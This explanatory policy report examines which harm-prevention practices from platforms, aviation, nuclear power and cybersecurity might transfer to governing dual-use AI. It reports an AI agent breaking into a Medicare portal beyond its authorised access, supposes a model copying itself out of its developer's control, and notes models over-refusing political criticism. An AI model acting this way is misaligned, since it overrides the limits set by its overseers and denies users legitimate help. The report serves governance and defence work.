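# Governing dual-use general-purpose AI: which harm-prevention practices from other domains transfer

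## Dual-use AI and the practices proposed for it

General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, can do many different tasks rather than one fixed job such as filtering spam. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines it by that breadth, as systems that produce text, images or audio and that people adapt to many specific jobs. A model's provider is the company that runs it and gives users access to it. Some developers also publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run this open-weight model without the developer's involvement.

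A technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An older and narrower sense of the word contrasts civilian with military use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in both senses and compares AI with human intelligence, which is dual-use because some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not. The comparison explains much of why AI is hard to govern. A government can list the chemicals that go into nerve agents and ask who is buying them, but it is much harder to draw up such a list for the ability to read code closely or explain a laboratory procedure, because ordinary users rely on the same ability all day.

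Online platforms, banks, airlines, nuclear operators, cybersecurity teams and gene-synthesis firms have each developed practices to prevent harms that resemble those of AI in some respect. People who work on AI governance have proposed borrowing many of these practices. Whether a practice would work for AI depends on whether the conditions it relies on in its current field also exist for AI.

### One request, two users

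Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source library for reading image files, and thousands of other programs include it. She gives the code to a model and asks it to find vulnerabilities. The model identifies a function that copies data from a file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length, so a malformed image could overwrite memory beyond the block. She adds the check and publishes a new version. A second person downloads the same code, makes the same request and gets the same answer. He creates a malformed image and sends it to people whose programs still contain the old version.

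The provider cannot tell the maintainer from the attacker by the request or the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme to give vetted users more freedom with the company's models, makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The two users differ in what they do with the answer, and they do it on machines the provider cannot see. Later requests may reveal the attacker, such as a request for code that takes control of a victim's computer. But the maintainer might ask for such code too, since a working demonstration persuades colleagues that a flaw is real, and professional testers break into systems with the owners' permission. Knowing who the user is would help, but the provider may not know.

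Refusing both users hinders defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions slow the spread of defensive tools, which are already in substantial use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI's code-scanning tool has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws in open-source software. A provider that refused every such request would give up fixes like these, while an attacker could still use an open-weight model offline, outside anyone's oversight.

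The attack on the image library is also an example of diffuse harm, harm spread over many actors, victims or small acts so that no single event or party accounts for it. Several thousand people may each lose a little, and none of them will know how the attacker found the flaw. The attacker could use one company's model to find it, another's to write the attack and a third's to draft the emails that carry it, and each provider would see only a fragment that looks like ordinary work. The connection to AI is also hard to establish from statistics. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in attacks may reflect help from AI or only better detection, and that reports from security firms rarely allow a confident attribution.

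Other harms from the same models come about differently. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may get laboratory advice that would be equally useful to a vaccine researcher, so this help is dual-use too. Yet some of the experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Each purchase is another chance for somebody to notice. If the attempt succeeds, however, no update can undo it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) mentions a harm with no attacker, the psychological damage that may build up in vulnerable people through long interaction with a model.

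These are differences in harm structure, meaning who causes a harm, where it is visible, how fast and severe it is, and whether it can be traced and undone.

### The candidate practices

Several of the proposals come from online platforms. Platforms recognise known child-abuse and terrorist material using shared databases of hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which lets a company recognise the file without storing or sharing it. A perceptual hash also matches slightly altered copies. Platforms also employ trust-and-safety teams, who write usage rules, detect and investigate abuse, and act against accounts. These teams sometimes make law-enforcement referrals, which means reporting a user to the police on the company's own initiative.

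A crisis protocol sets out in advance what several organisations will do, and whom they will tell, once a defined emergency begins. Platforms have such protocols for livestreamed terrorist attacks. In public health, the International Health Regulations require states to report warning signals within a fixed time, as Mengesha describes.

Firms in the same sector often share information about security threats through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker before the public. Aviation and nuclear power rely on incident reports, which are formal notices to an authority or shared body that a defined harmful event has occurred. Operators must often report near misses too, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Banks verify customers' identities before opening an account, and gene-synthesis firms,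 which make DNA to order, screen both the sequence and the buyer. The Next Web likens OpenAI's identity checks for users of its cybersecurity model to the banks' rules.

### Borrowing since 2018

In February 2017, a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues published a report that grew out of it a year later. One of their four main recommendations was to identify best practices in fields with "more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns", such as computer security, and import them where they applied. They also posed a separate research question about what AI could learn from the norms and institutions applied to other dual-use technologies.

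An appendix covered confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems, an arrangement modelled on ISACs for sharing hazardous capabilities among vetted organisations, and monitoring of computing hardware similar to the monitoring of fissile material by inspectors. It also covered "central access", in which customers use a model over a network without obtaining it, as providers now offer most of the strongest models. The appendix listed questions about each idea, including what the equivalent of patching is for an AI system, how effectively a provider can determine whether a use is malicious, and how separate groups could trust one another enough to share. The paper covered only deliberate attacks and left out harms that arise from the interaction of people who mean no harm, so its questions address only part of diffuse harm.

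A year later, OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released the model in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that OpenAI's critics also used comparisons with computer security to argue against its approach. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to such models just as security researchers need access to their tools. One of two master's students who had replicated GPT-2 objected that software flaws often stay unpublished for only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

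Shevlane and Dafoe asked why disclosure works for software. They argue that publishing knowledge helps attackers to the extent that they could not have found it themselves and are able to use it. It helps defenders to the extent that a fix exists and reaches the people who need it. These criteria favor disclosing software flaws, because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, a patch often takes only weeks and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users.

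Publishing a weakness is riskier when the weakness is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to that building, and there was no simple and complete remedy short of abandoning the master-key system. Readers' inability to tell machine-written reviews from real ones seems similarly hard to fix, because people can't be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

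Their reasoning gives a different result for the image library, where the model has found an ordinary software flaw that can be patched. The usual disclosure norms apply there much as before, provided that users update before attackers exploit the flaw. So the analogy with computer security can hold for some things a model does but not for others.

### What a shared label leaves out

Analogies influence policy whether or not they fit. *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, cites a 2011 study in which describing crime as a "beast" increased participants' support for law-and-order measures, while describing it as a "virus" increased their support for public-health-style measures, though a majority favoured law-and-order measures under both descriptions. The review also warns that an analogy may miss a key trait of a technology or suggest one it lacks, and that settling on one analogy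 hides the alternatives.

The label "dual-use" can mislead in this way because it means only that a thing has good and bad uses, not how the bad use unfolds. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements and gives AI's dual-use potential as the reason they are especially relevant to it. But the five differ on inspection, which matters a great deal to anyone borrowing from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons can both send inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues reasonably infer that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification, but AI's dual-use potential doesn't tell us whether it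 offers inspectors anything as visible as a reactor or a chemical plant.

The nuclear comparison has received the most attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers typically justify the comparison by the transformative potential of both technologies, their dual-use nature and the scale of the possible harm. They also list differences: AI is software and has no physical bulk, it advances very fast, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads cheaply once its weights are available. Controls on uranium are effective because bomb-makers must obtain fissile material.

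Hatz still sees value in the comparison despite these differences. If a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology would fail for AI, learning why is useful, and old proposals for international control can widen the range of ideas that governments are willing to discuss. Similarly, *Beyond Training*, a 2026 study of how to govern models while they are in use, cites the view that nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds aviation and clinical trials imperfect models for AI because AI capabilities change quickly, so what an audit before release must assess keeps changing, and because people disagree more about what to measure in a model than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

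These judgements seem right, but they are too general to act on. Every analogy is imperfect, and a regulator considering incident reporting modelled on aviation's needs to know which differences between aviation and AI would stop it from working.

### Seven transfer conditions

A transfer condition is something that a practice relies on in its home domain and that must also be present in AI for the practice to work there. This report compares the practices using the seven conditions below. The list is the report's own rather than taken from the literature, and someone else might reasonably draw up a different one.

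| Condition | What has to hold | Practice that leans on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The harmful thing comes back in recognisable form | Hash databases |
| Sharing | Rivals can exchange what they know | Threat sharing |
| Discernment | Someone can see misuse and tell it from ordinary use | Trust-and-safety teams |
| Action | A warning reaches someone able to act on it | Police referral |
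| Trigger | The emergency has a clear start | Crisis protocols |
| Learning | Failures are frequent and survivable enough to learn from | Incident reporting |
| Gate | Misusers must pass a checkpoint | Customer and supplier checks |

The third column simplifies, because most practices need more than one condition. A hash database is of little use if companies in the industry will not share it, and a police referral requires someone to have already identified the dangerous user. Discernment is therefore needed especially often. In the image library case, it is missing at the first request, and any practice that starts from a provider's suspicion has the same problem.

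The trigger and learning conditions draw partly on Mengesha, who observes that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear incident or a disease outbreak. For example, if a model partly copied itself out of its developer's control and then did nothing further, the people responsible would have to decide whether an emergency had begun. Mengesha also doubts that AI governance can learn by doing as older regimes did, because the harms may become more severe while the time to respond gets shorter. The learning condition therefore has two parts, frequency and survivability, and a harm can meet one without the other. Small frauds are both frequent and survivable, while a deliberately started pandemic might be neither.

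Whether a condition holds therefore usually depends on the particular harm and how someone accesses the model. A person who needs synthetic DNA may have to pass a check by the supplier even if the advice came from an open-weight model, but the attacker with the malformed image faces no check when he runs a similar model on his own computer.

The reason for a failure also matters, because it determines whether a change in the law could help. Companies may decline to share what they know because they fear competition law or lawsuits, and a legislature can address either concern. But if a model writes each harmful text afresh, the texts do not recur as matching files, and no change in the law will remove that technical obstacle.

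## The case for borrowing from online platforms

People who have spent years making social media safer often see AI as a continuation of that work. Magid (2026), in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI*, reports that Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust-and-safety organisation, told the profession's annual conference in July that AI safety was the next evolution of trust and safety rather than a new discipline. Members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, also want AI companies to learn from platforms. So do several counter-terrorism researchers and Jacinda Ardern, who was New Zealand's prime minister during the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack.

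Proponents want to borrow different things, but their reasoning is much the same. They argue that AI companies face a problem that platforms faced first, that platforms lost years before they dealt with it together, and that the staff, rules and alliances platforms eventually built are available now.

### A familiar problem

Chatbots, like social networks, serve users across most of the world. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, argue that a worldwide policy needs local political and cultural knowledge as well as consistency across borders. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which deals daily with the ambiguity of much harmful speech, and they expect AI companies to face the same difficulty. Meta forbids its AI models to engage in "impersonation" and "disinformation", and somebody has to decide what those words cover. The Board has had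 to judge whether a hateful term was satire and whether a political slogan was a real call to violence. A chatbot asked to write a speech in a living politician's voice raises a similar question.

Platforms also face opponents who adapt. Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, reviews research by the political scientist Tamar Mitts on more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations. Mitts found that these groups deliberately moved between platforms in search of a large audience and a low risk of suspension. Users who moved to Gab, a less regulated site, after Twitter banned them became more likely to post hateful content there. Similarly, an AI company that blocks a determined user may only send them to a competitor.

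Another reason to borrow from platforms is that legislation is slow. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, consider it necessary but think the delay is structural, because companies have moved on to the next generation of technology by the time legislators respond to the last. The NZ Herald reported that Ardern made a similar argument in the Washington Post in 2023, writing that AI was changing too fast for "any single regulatory fix".

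Supporters of borrowing from platforms admit that the comparison with AI companies has limits. Carozza and Nossel note that platforms mainly judge what users post, whereas disputes about chatbots concern what the company's own product tells the user. American law generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but most legal experts expect no such shield for chatbots. These differences arguably strengthen the case for borrowing, because an AI company has more control over what its chatbot says and more to lose from it.

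A more serious limit is that much dual-use help has little to do with expression. The person who asked a model to find the flaw in an image library did not defame, incite or deceive anyone in the conversation, and no rule about speech would have distinguished him from the maintainer. The resemblance to online platforms is closest for propaganda, harassment, self-harm and radicalisation.

### The years platforms lost

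Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, makes the argument about time most fully. She worked on safety at TikTok, and the "techlash" in her title is the public backlash against technology companies that peaked around 2018. Islamic State had been posting propaganda for years before the industry had a formal way to share intelligence about it. In June 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which companies share hashes of terrorist material and coordinate during attacks. Meanwhile, governments reacted to each crisis with laws that Vykhrest considers too blunt, such as Germany's NetzDG on illegal online speech.

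AI gives companies less time for this, she argues, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. She wants them to start from what platforms learned late:

- put regional and subject experts inside safety teams, where they take part in decisions
- assess risks before building a product, because adding safety afterwards costs more and works less well
- publish failures as well as successes
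- prepare to detect and respond to harms nobody foresaw
- involve the people most likely to be hurt

AI companies have joined the alliances at an earlier stage than the platforms that founded them. In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Christchurch Call, the agreement between governments and companies that Ardern launched with France after the attack. Ardern told Axios, in *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, that the companies, in their openness, seemed to acknowledge social media's history of "harm first, retrofit solutions later". By August 2025 Anthropic had also joined GIFCT, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*.

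How much time this saves depends on why platforms were slow. If they didn't know how to moderate well or cooperate, AI companies can be told how. But Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, argues that social media's scandals came about because companies profited from letting their platforms run freely and from feeding people whatever held their attention. AI companies compete for users too, and knowing what went wrong at Facebook does not remove that pressure. The Call also carries virtually no reporting requirements, as Axios pointed out, so a company can take credit for membership while cutting the staff who do the work.

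### What already exists

Trust and safety is a large profession that organised only recently. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites the Trust & Safety Professional Association's estimate of more than 100,000 practitioners worldwide. The association dates from 2020, an academic journal followed in 2021, and the first TrustCon took place in 2022.

Platforms have written far more detailed rules than AI companies have. Carozza and Nossel counted roughly 80 pages of public community standards at Meta, compared with just over three pages of use policy for Meta's AI and about 1,000 words of guidelines at OpenAI. But they do not consider length sufficient. In early 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude that also ran to 80 pages, and Nossel objected that it described the model's intended character at length without giving users any right to an explanation or an appeal.

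The GIFCT alliance counts 39 member companies in its annual report, seven of which joined in 2025 (GIFCT, 2026). In *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, Ardern describes the Christchurch Call as a coalition of more than 120 governments, companies and civil-society groups whose leaders set priorities each year while a small secretariat runs the working groups. She proposes using this arrangement to govern AI in general, beyond terrorist content.

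### Recourse and outside oversight

The Oversight Board's members mostly ask for procedures. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a person. They want companies to bring in extra human expertise during wars and disasters, and to stop models from regenerating material the company has removed for good reason. Yoshino and Lemos also propose an independent body that issues binding decisions with published reasons. The company could not withdraw the body's funding or dismiss its members at will, and would have to respond publicly even to advice it was free to reject.

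The Board has begun to apply its experience to AI. It tested models from several companies and found that they refused to produce political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). This harm is a good example of what the platform tradition adds, because someone looking only for dangerous answers could easily miss it.

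Yoshino and Lemos go further and apply their model to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that evade democratic control, because in each case a private company holds great power over the public. Their argument about who should check the company may well be right, but it doesn't show that a board which reviews decisions about posts could recognise a dangerous request for laboratory advice.

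### Terrorism: the GIFCT report and Heath's proposal

Counter-terrorism researchers have made the most specific proposals. In December 2025, GIFCT published a report by its AI working group (GIFCT, 2025). The group's work represents the views of independent experts, not necessarily those of GIFCT. The group rated help with planning attacks, such as information about weapons and tactics, among the priority threats. It judged AI-assisted attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials less likely but more damaging. It considered recruitment less prevalent than either attack planning or radicalisation. The group thought AI mainly speeds up existing low-tech methods, and did not expect it to replace every step towards an attack.

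The working group sorted the available countermeasures and listed the weaknesses of each:

| Type of measure | Examples | Limits the group lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), refusal training | Quality varies drastically; needs complex, sensitive data; can be costly |
| Hardware and technical | Encrypted safeguards, locks against modification | Mostly untested at scale; cannot address every behavioural risk |
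| Content moderation | Prompt filters, removal of harmful outputs, user reports | Gaps across languages and regions; over-moderation; small firms lack resources |
| Collaboration | Shared red-teaming, outside review, trusted flaggers | Legal and privacy constraints; few small AI firms take part |

The group adds that open-source models without safeguards leave a system-wide risk, and that these measures can rarely prevent determined misuse. It also found limited evidence on whether companies deploy them sufficiently. People within the platform tradition are thus making a modest claim about what borrowing can achieve. GIFCT also plans modest next steps, starting with a shared portal where members can follow threats and exchange indicators, and later a privacy-respecting way to trace how campaigns move between services.

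In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) calls for something closer to an intelligence service. He argues that AI companies' risk frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk area. Their usage policies forbid terrorist use, and OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. But a person planning a knife attack or writing recruitment material falls outside the categories that receive the most testing.

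Heath proposes a dedicated pipeline, possibly inside GIFCT, modelled on an ISAC. Platforms, AI companies and governments would send in what they had seen, analysts would validate it, and the results would go back to everyone able to use them. The pipeline would handle jailbreak patterns and "model misuse signatures" as well as hashes, because synthetic media can evade existing tools, which recognise specific files. He also recommends regular red-teaming on terrorism and permanently funded specialists in bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

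The proposal addresses a real problem. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who has suggested an AI threat fusion centre, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*) that critical information is scattered among intelligence agencies, companies and independent researchers. But Heath does not define the misuse signatures that the pipeline would carry. A useful signature would have to describe a pattern of conversation precisely enough to identify a terrorist without also flagging a novelist or a historian. Heath acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the threat overstated, though he thinks recent research counts against them. He also has a professional interest in more red-teaming, because he runs a company that turns its results into governance advice.

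### The platforms' own record

An obvious objection is that platforms are a poor model because several have been cutting back their trust-and-safety work. Twitter cut its trust-and-safety team heavily after Elon Musk bought the company, and Fortune (2023) reported further cuts in January 2023 to the staff handling misinformation policy and appeals. In July 2025, Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft and new exceptions in Meta's rules that allowed hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people. The same article reports that X dropped an outside vendor it had used to detect child-abuse material, and that advertisements for such material then appeared on the site at a rate of hundreds of posts an hour.

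The cuts have continued in 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes Meta's plan to rely less on contracted reviewers, and RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok intends to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety. These cuts are harder to interpret than Twitter's because both companies say better technology will take over the work, and enforcement won't necessarily weaken if the models are good enough.

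The alliances depend on the same companies. Stabile notes that X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024 and warns that the shared database will lose value if large platforms contribute fewer hashes. Even the Oversight Board depends on Meta, which reduced the Board's funding this year and has told members that it may stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. The Board would like to work with AI companies, but Quartz (2026) reports that this requires changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved forward with.

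Defenders reply that the retreat is only partial. Carozza and Nossel call the containment of social media's harms "at best, a work in progress", but they note that even Musk's X still removes child exploitation and harassment, and that Meta kept most of its rules. Trust-and-safety workers told Platformer that their jobs had changed little, partly because new laws had forced companies to attend to child safety. Stabile criticizes GIFCT's dependence on large platforms but credits its incident protocols with limiting the spread of attackers' videos and manifestos.

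The defenders also draw lessons from the failures. Nossel says that critics who call the Board toothless strengthen the argument for recourse that works, and the funding guarantee that Yoshino and Lemos ask for would prevent the kind of pressure Meta can now apply. This is a good answer for knowledge, because an investigator's experience remains useful after a layoff and an AI company can hire her. It is a weaker answer for the alliances, which work only while their members keep contributing, and it means conceding that voluntary commitments did not hold under political and budget pressure. Anyone who accepts it should probably want legal duties as well. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, makes such a case by urging Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its planned law for platforms.

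### Recurrence, discernment and trigger

Even if it were well funded and sincerely pursued, this programme would depend on three of the transfer conditions holding for AI. The recurrence condition applies to Heath's pipeline as well as to hash databases, because the pipeline would work only if jailbreaks or patterns of misuse returned in a form that a second company could recognise.

Harmful use is harder to recognize with a chatbot than on a platform. Other users can report a public post, but often the only person who sees a chatbot's harmful answer is the one who asked for it. GIFCT's working group also warns that the early signs of misuse often look benign in isolation.

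The trigger for a response is also easier to see on a platform. GIFCT activated its incident response framework 14 times in 2025, and every member can recognise a livestreamed shooting as the moment to act. If a chatbot feeds one person's grievance over several months, there may never be such a clear moment.

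## The case for borrowing from hazardous industries and cybersecurity

Researchers who look to aviation, nuclear power, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity worry mostly about failures that could be rare, severe and too large for one company to contain. People in those fields assume some safeguard will eventually fail and decide beforehand who will do what when it does. Supporters of this approach think AI companies have worked seriously to prevent failures but have done very little to prepare for them.

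Many specialists expect prevention to fall short. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%, but no risk's average fell below 5%.

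Some of these experts volunteered for the survey, and several of the risks have no historical frequencies to check an estimate against. The figures are therefore better evidence of how worried specialists are than of how often disasters will happen. Still, even a much smaller chance than they estimated would be a reason to plan for failure.

### Prevention without a plan for failure

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In their policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name capabilities that would make a model dangerous and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Mengesha credits the companies with firm commitments, including promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but objects that each policy covers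 only one company's decisions about its own models, one hazard at a time.

Suppose a cyberattack carried out with a model's help disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. The AI company, its cloud provider, the laboratory and the health authority would each have part of the solution. Unless they had planned together, they would have to coordinate for the first time during the emergency, or act without knowing what the others intended.

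Mengesha thinks prevention still offers the greatest expected benefit against the gravest risks, and he does not want less of it. But he argues that additional effort would do the most good in preparation, because even safeguards that are 99% reliable are unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system, and because preparation has received so little attention that more of it could achieve a lot.

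Mengesha explains the neglect through incentives. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby or narrows a release pays the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a published promise limits their managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Anthropic has a rule that depends on what others do, but it allows the company to lower a safeguard if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without one. Mengesha regards this as relaxing commitments.

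Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations. The players all wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but they stopped investing enough to prevent it when they were unsure where the danger point lay. AI companies also disagree about where danger begins, and none knows how the others would respond.

Saeri and colleagues found a related mismatch. Their experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Airline passengers also depend on others for their safety, but binding standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people who maintain the aircraft. Comparable pressure on AI developers is new or absent.

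### Nine days in Canberra

A breach in Australia is an example of poor coordination. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs.

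On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first dealt with the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

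OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay may have done little harm. An agreed contact and deadline would probably have shortened those nine days and the month between OpenAI recording the incident and sending its email. They would not have shortened the nearly two months before that, when OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach.

### A registry of if-then plans

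Mengesha finds similar arrangements in nuclear safety, public health and the protection of critical infrastructure. Organisations commit in advance to notify one another, adopt compatible procedures and meet in permanent bodies. In the United States, for instance, a designated agency for each critical sector convenes that sector's owners and operators through standing channels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains a common scale for nuclear events, so officials in different countries can discuss an accident's severity without first agreeing on terms.

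He proposes a Scenario Response Registry to do similar work for AI. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario. In each plan, the organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do, and what staff and money it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts.

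Suppose thousands of AI agents on rented servers are defrauding bank customers. The AI company plans to alert the cloud provider and wait for the servers to go down. The cloud provider plans to shut servers down only after a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the agents running for days. The authority could spot this problem by reading both plans in advance and ask the companies to fix it.

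A company that filed a good plan would receive benefits such as lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when a trigger it had set itself was met. Anyone could read the scenarios, but the plans might be limited to the organisations involved, since a plan can reveal weaknesses.

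Mengesha considers a worldwide scheme unrealistic while states and companies distrust one another. He would start within one country, between two allies or among a few companies, using procedures compatible enough for these smaller schemes to join up later. The smallest useful version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency.

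He also admits that companies might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. Some object that nobody could enforce the plans, and he replies that starting with an imperfect scheme is better than waiting for a perfect one. That is reasonable as long as the exercises are demanding enough to reveal which companies cannot carry out their plans. But he has not tested the registry, so the case for it rests on how similar schemes have worked elsewhere.

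### The nuclear operators' example

The American nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the industry as a whole. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes how plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants, grades their operators and spreads good practice, mostly by peer pressure. It later also gained financial leverage, because owners must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses its inspections in setting premiums.

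Federal regulators back this arrangement with the power to revoke a plant's licence. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulators. Trout credits the combined system with substantially raising safety across the industry.

AI companies may share a reputation in the same way, since one company's disaster could set off a backlash against all of them. But this also tempts each company to rely on its rivals' caution. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint safety body, may be the beginnings of a similar institute but has a very long way to go. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer, to force companies to cooperate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.

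The precedent probably makes cooperation among AI companies look easier than it would be. Most American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

### What five security agreements teach

The problem is harder for international agreements, because their members may be enemies. Wasil and colleagues compare five arrangements for dual-use technologies, each of which has had trouble with at least one member.

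| Agreement | How members check compliance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections of nuclear facilities | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, plus challenge inspections at short notice | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
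| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Information exchange only | Russia impeded updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual self-reports | The Soviet Union hid a programme that employed over 50,000 people |

Besides strong verification, Wasil and colleagues recommend technical staff who can keep up with a changing technology, and benefits for countries that join, such as the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy. Leading powers usually receive guaranteed seats or extra influence, while other seats go to countries from each region. Openness risks letting inspectors learn commercial or state secrets. Enforcement often depends on another body. The nuclear and chemical inspectors can refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

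These agreements bind governments, so they offer only limited guidance on rules for companies. The biological convention is still relevant to Mengesha's registry, because the registry would also depend on what its members chose to report. Mengesha suggests that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitment. This seems plausible for a company that wants help in an emergency, but much less so for one that wants to hide a dangerous capability.

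### What 76 experts preferred

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports an expert survey on 27 measures drawn from the literature and refined at a workshop. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed it. These experts specialized in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety (including those from weapons of mass destruction), and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

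Three measures won more than 60% agreement for every risk and appeared in more than 40% of the experts' lists of ten:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70–91% agreement, depending on the risk)
- risk assessments before release (70–86%)
- audits by outsiders before release (62–87%)

Several experts compared the first of these with reporting in aviation. The agreement is useful to a regulator deciding what to try first, because it comes from people who study very different harms. But Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Much of the dispute is about whether those things would happen. The survey also did not account for costs, and only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited.

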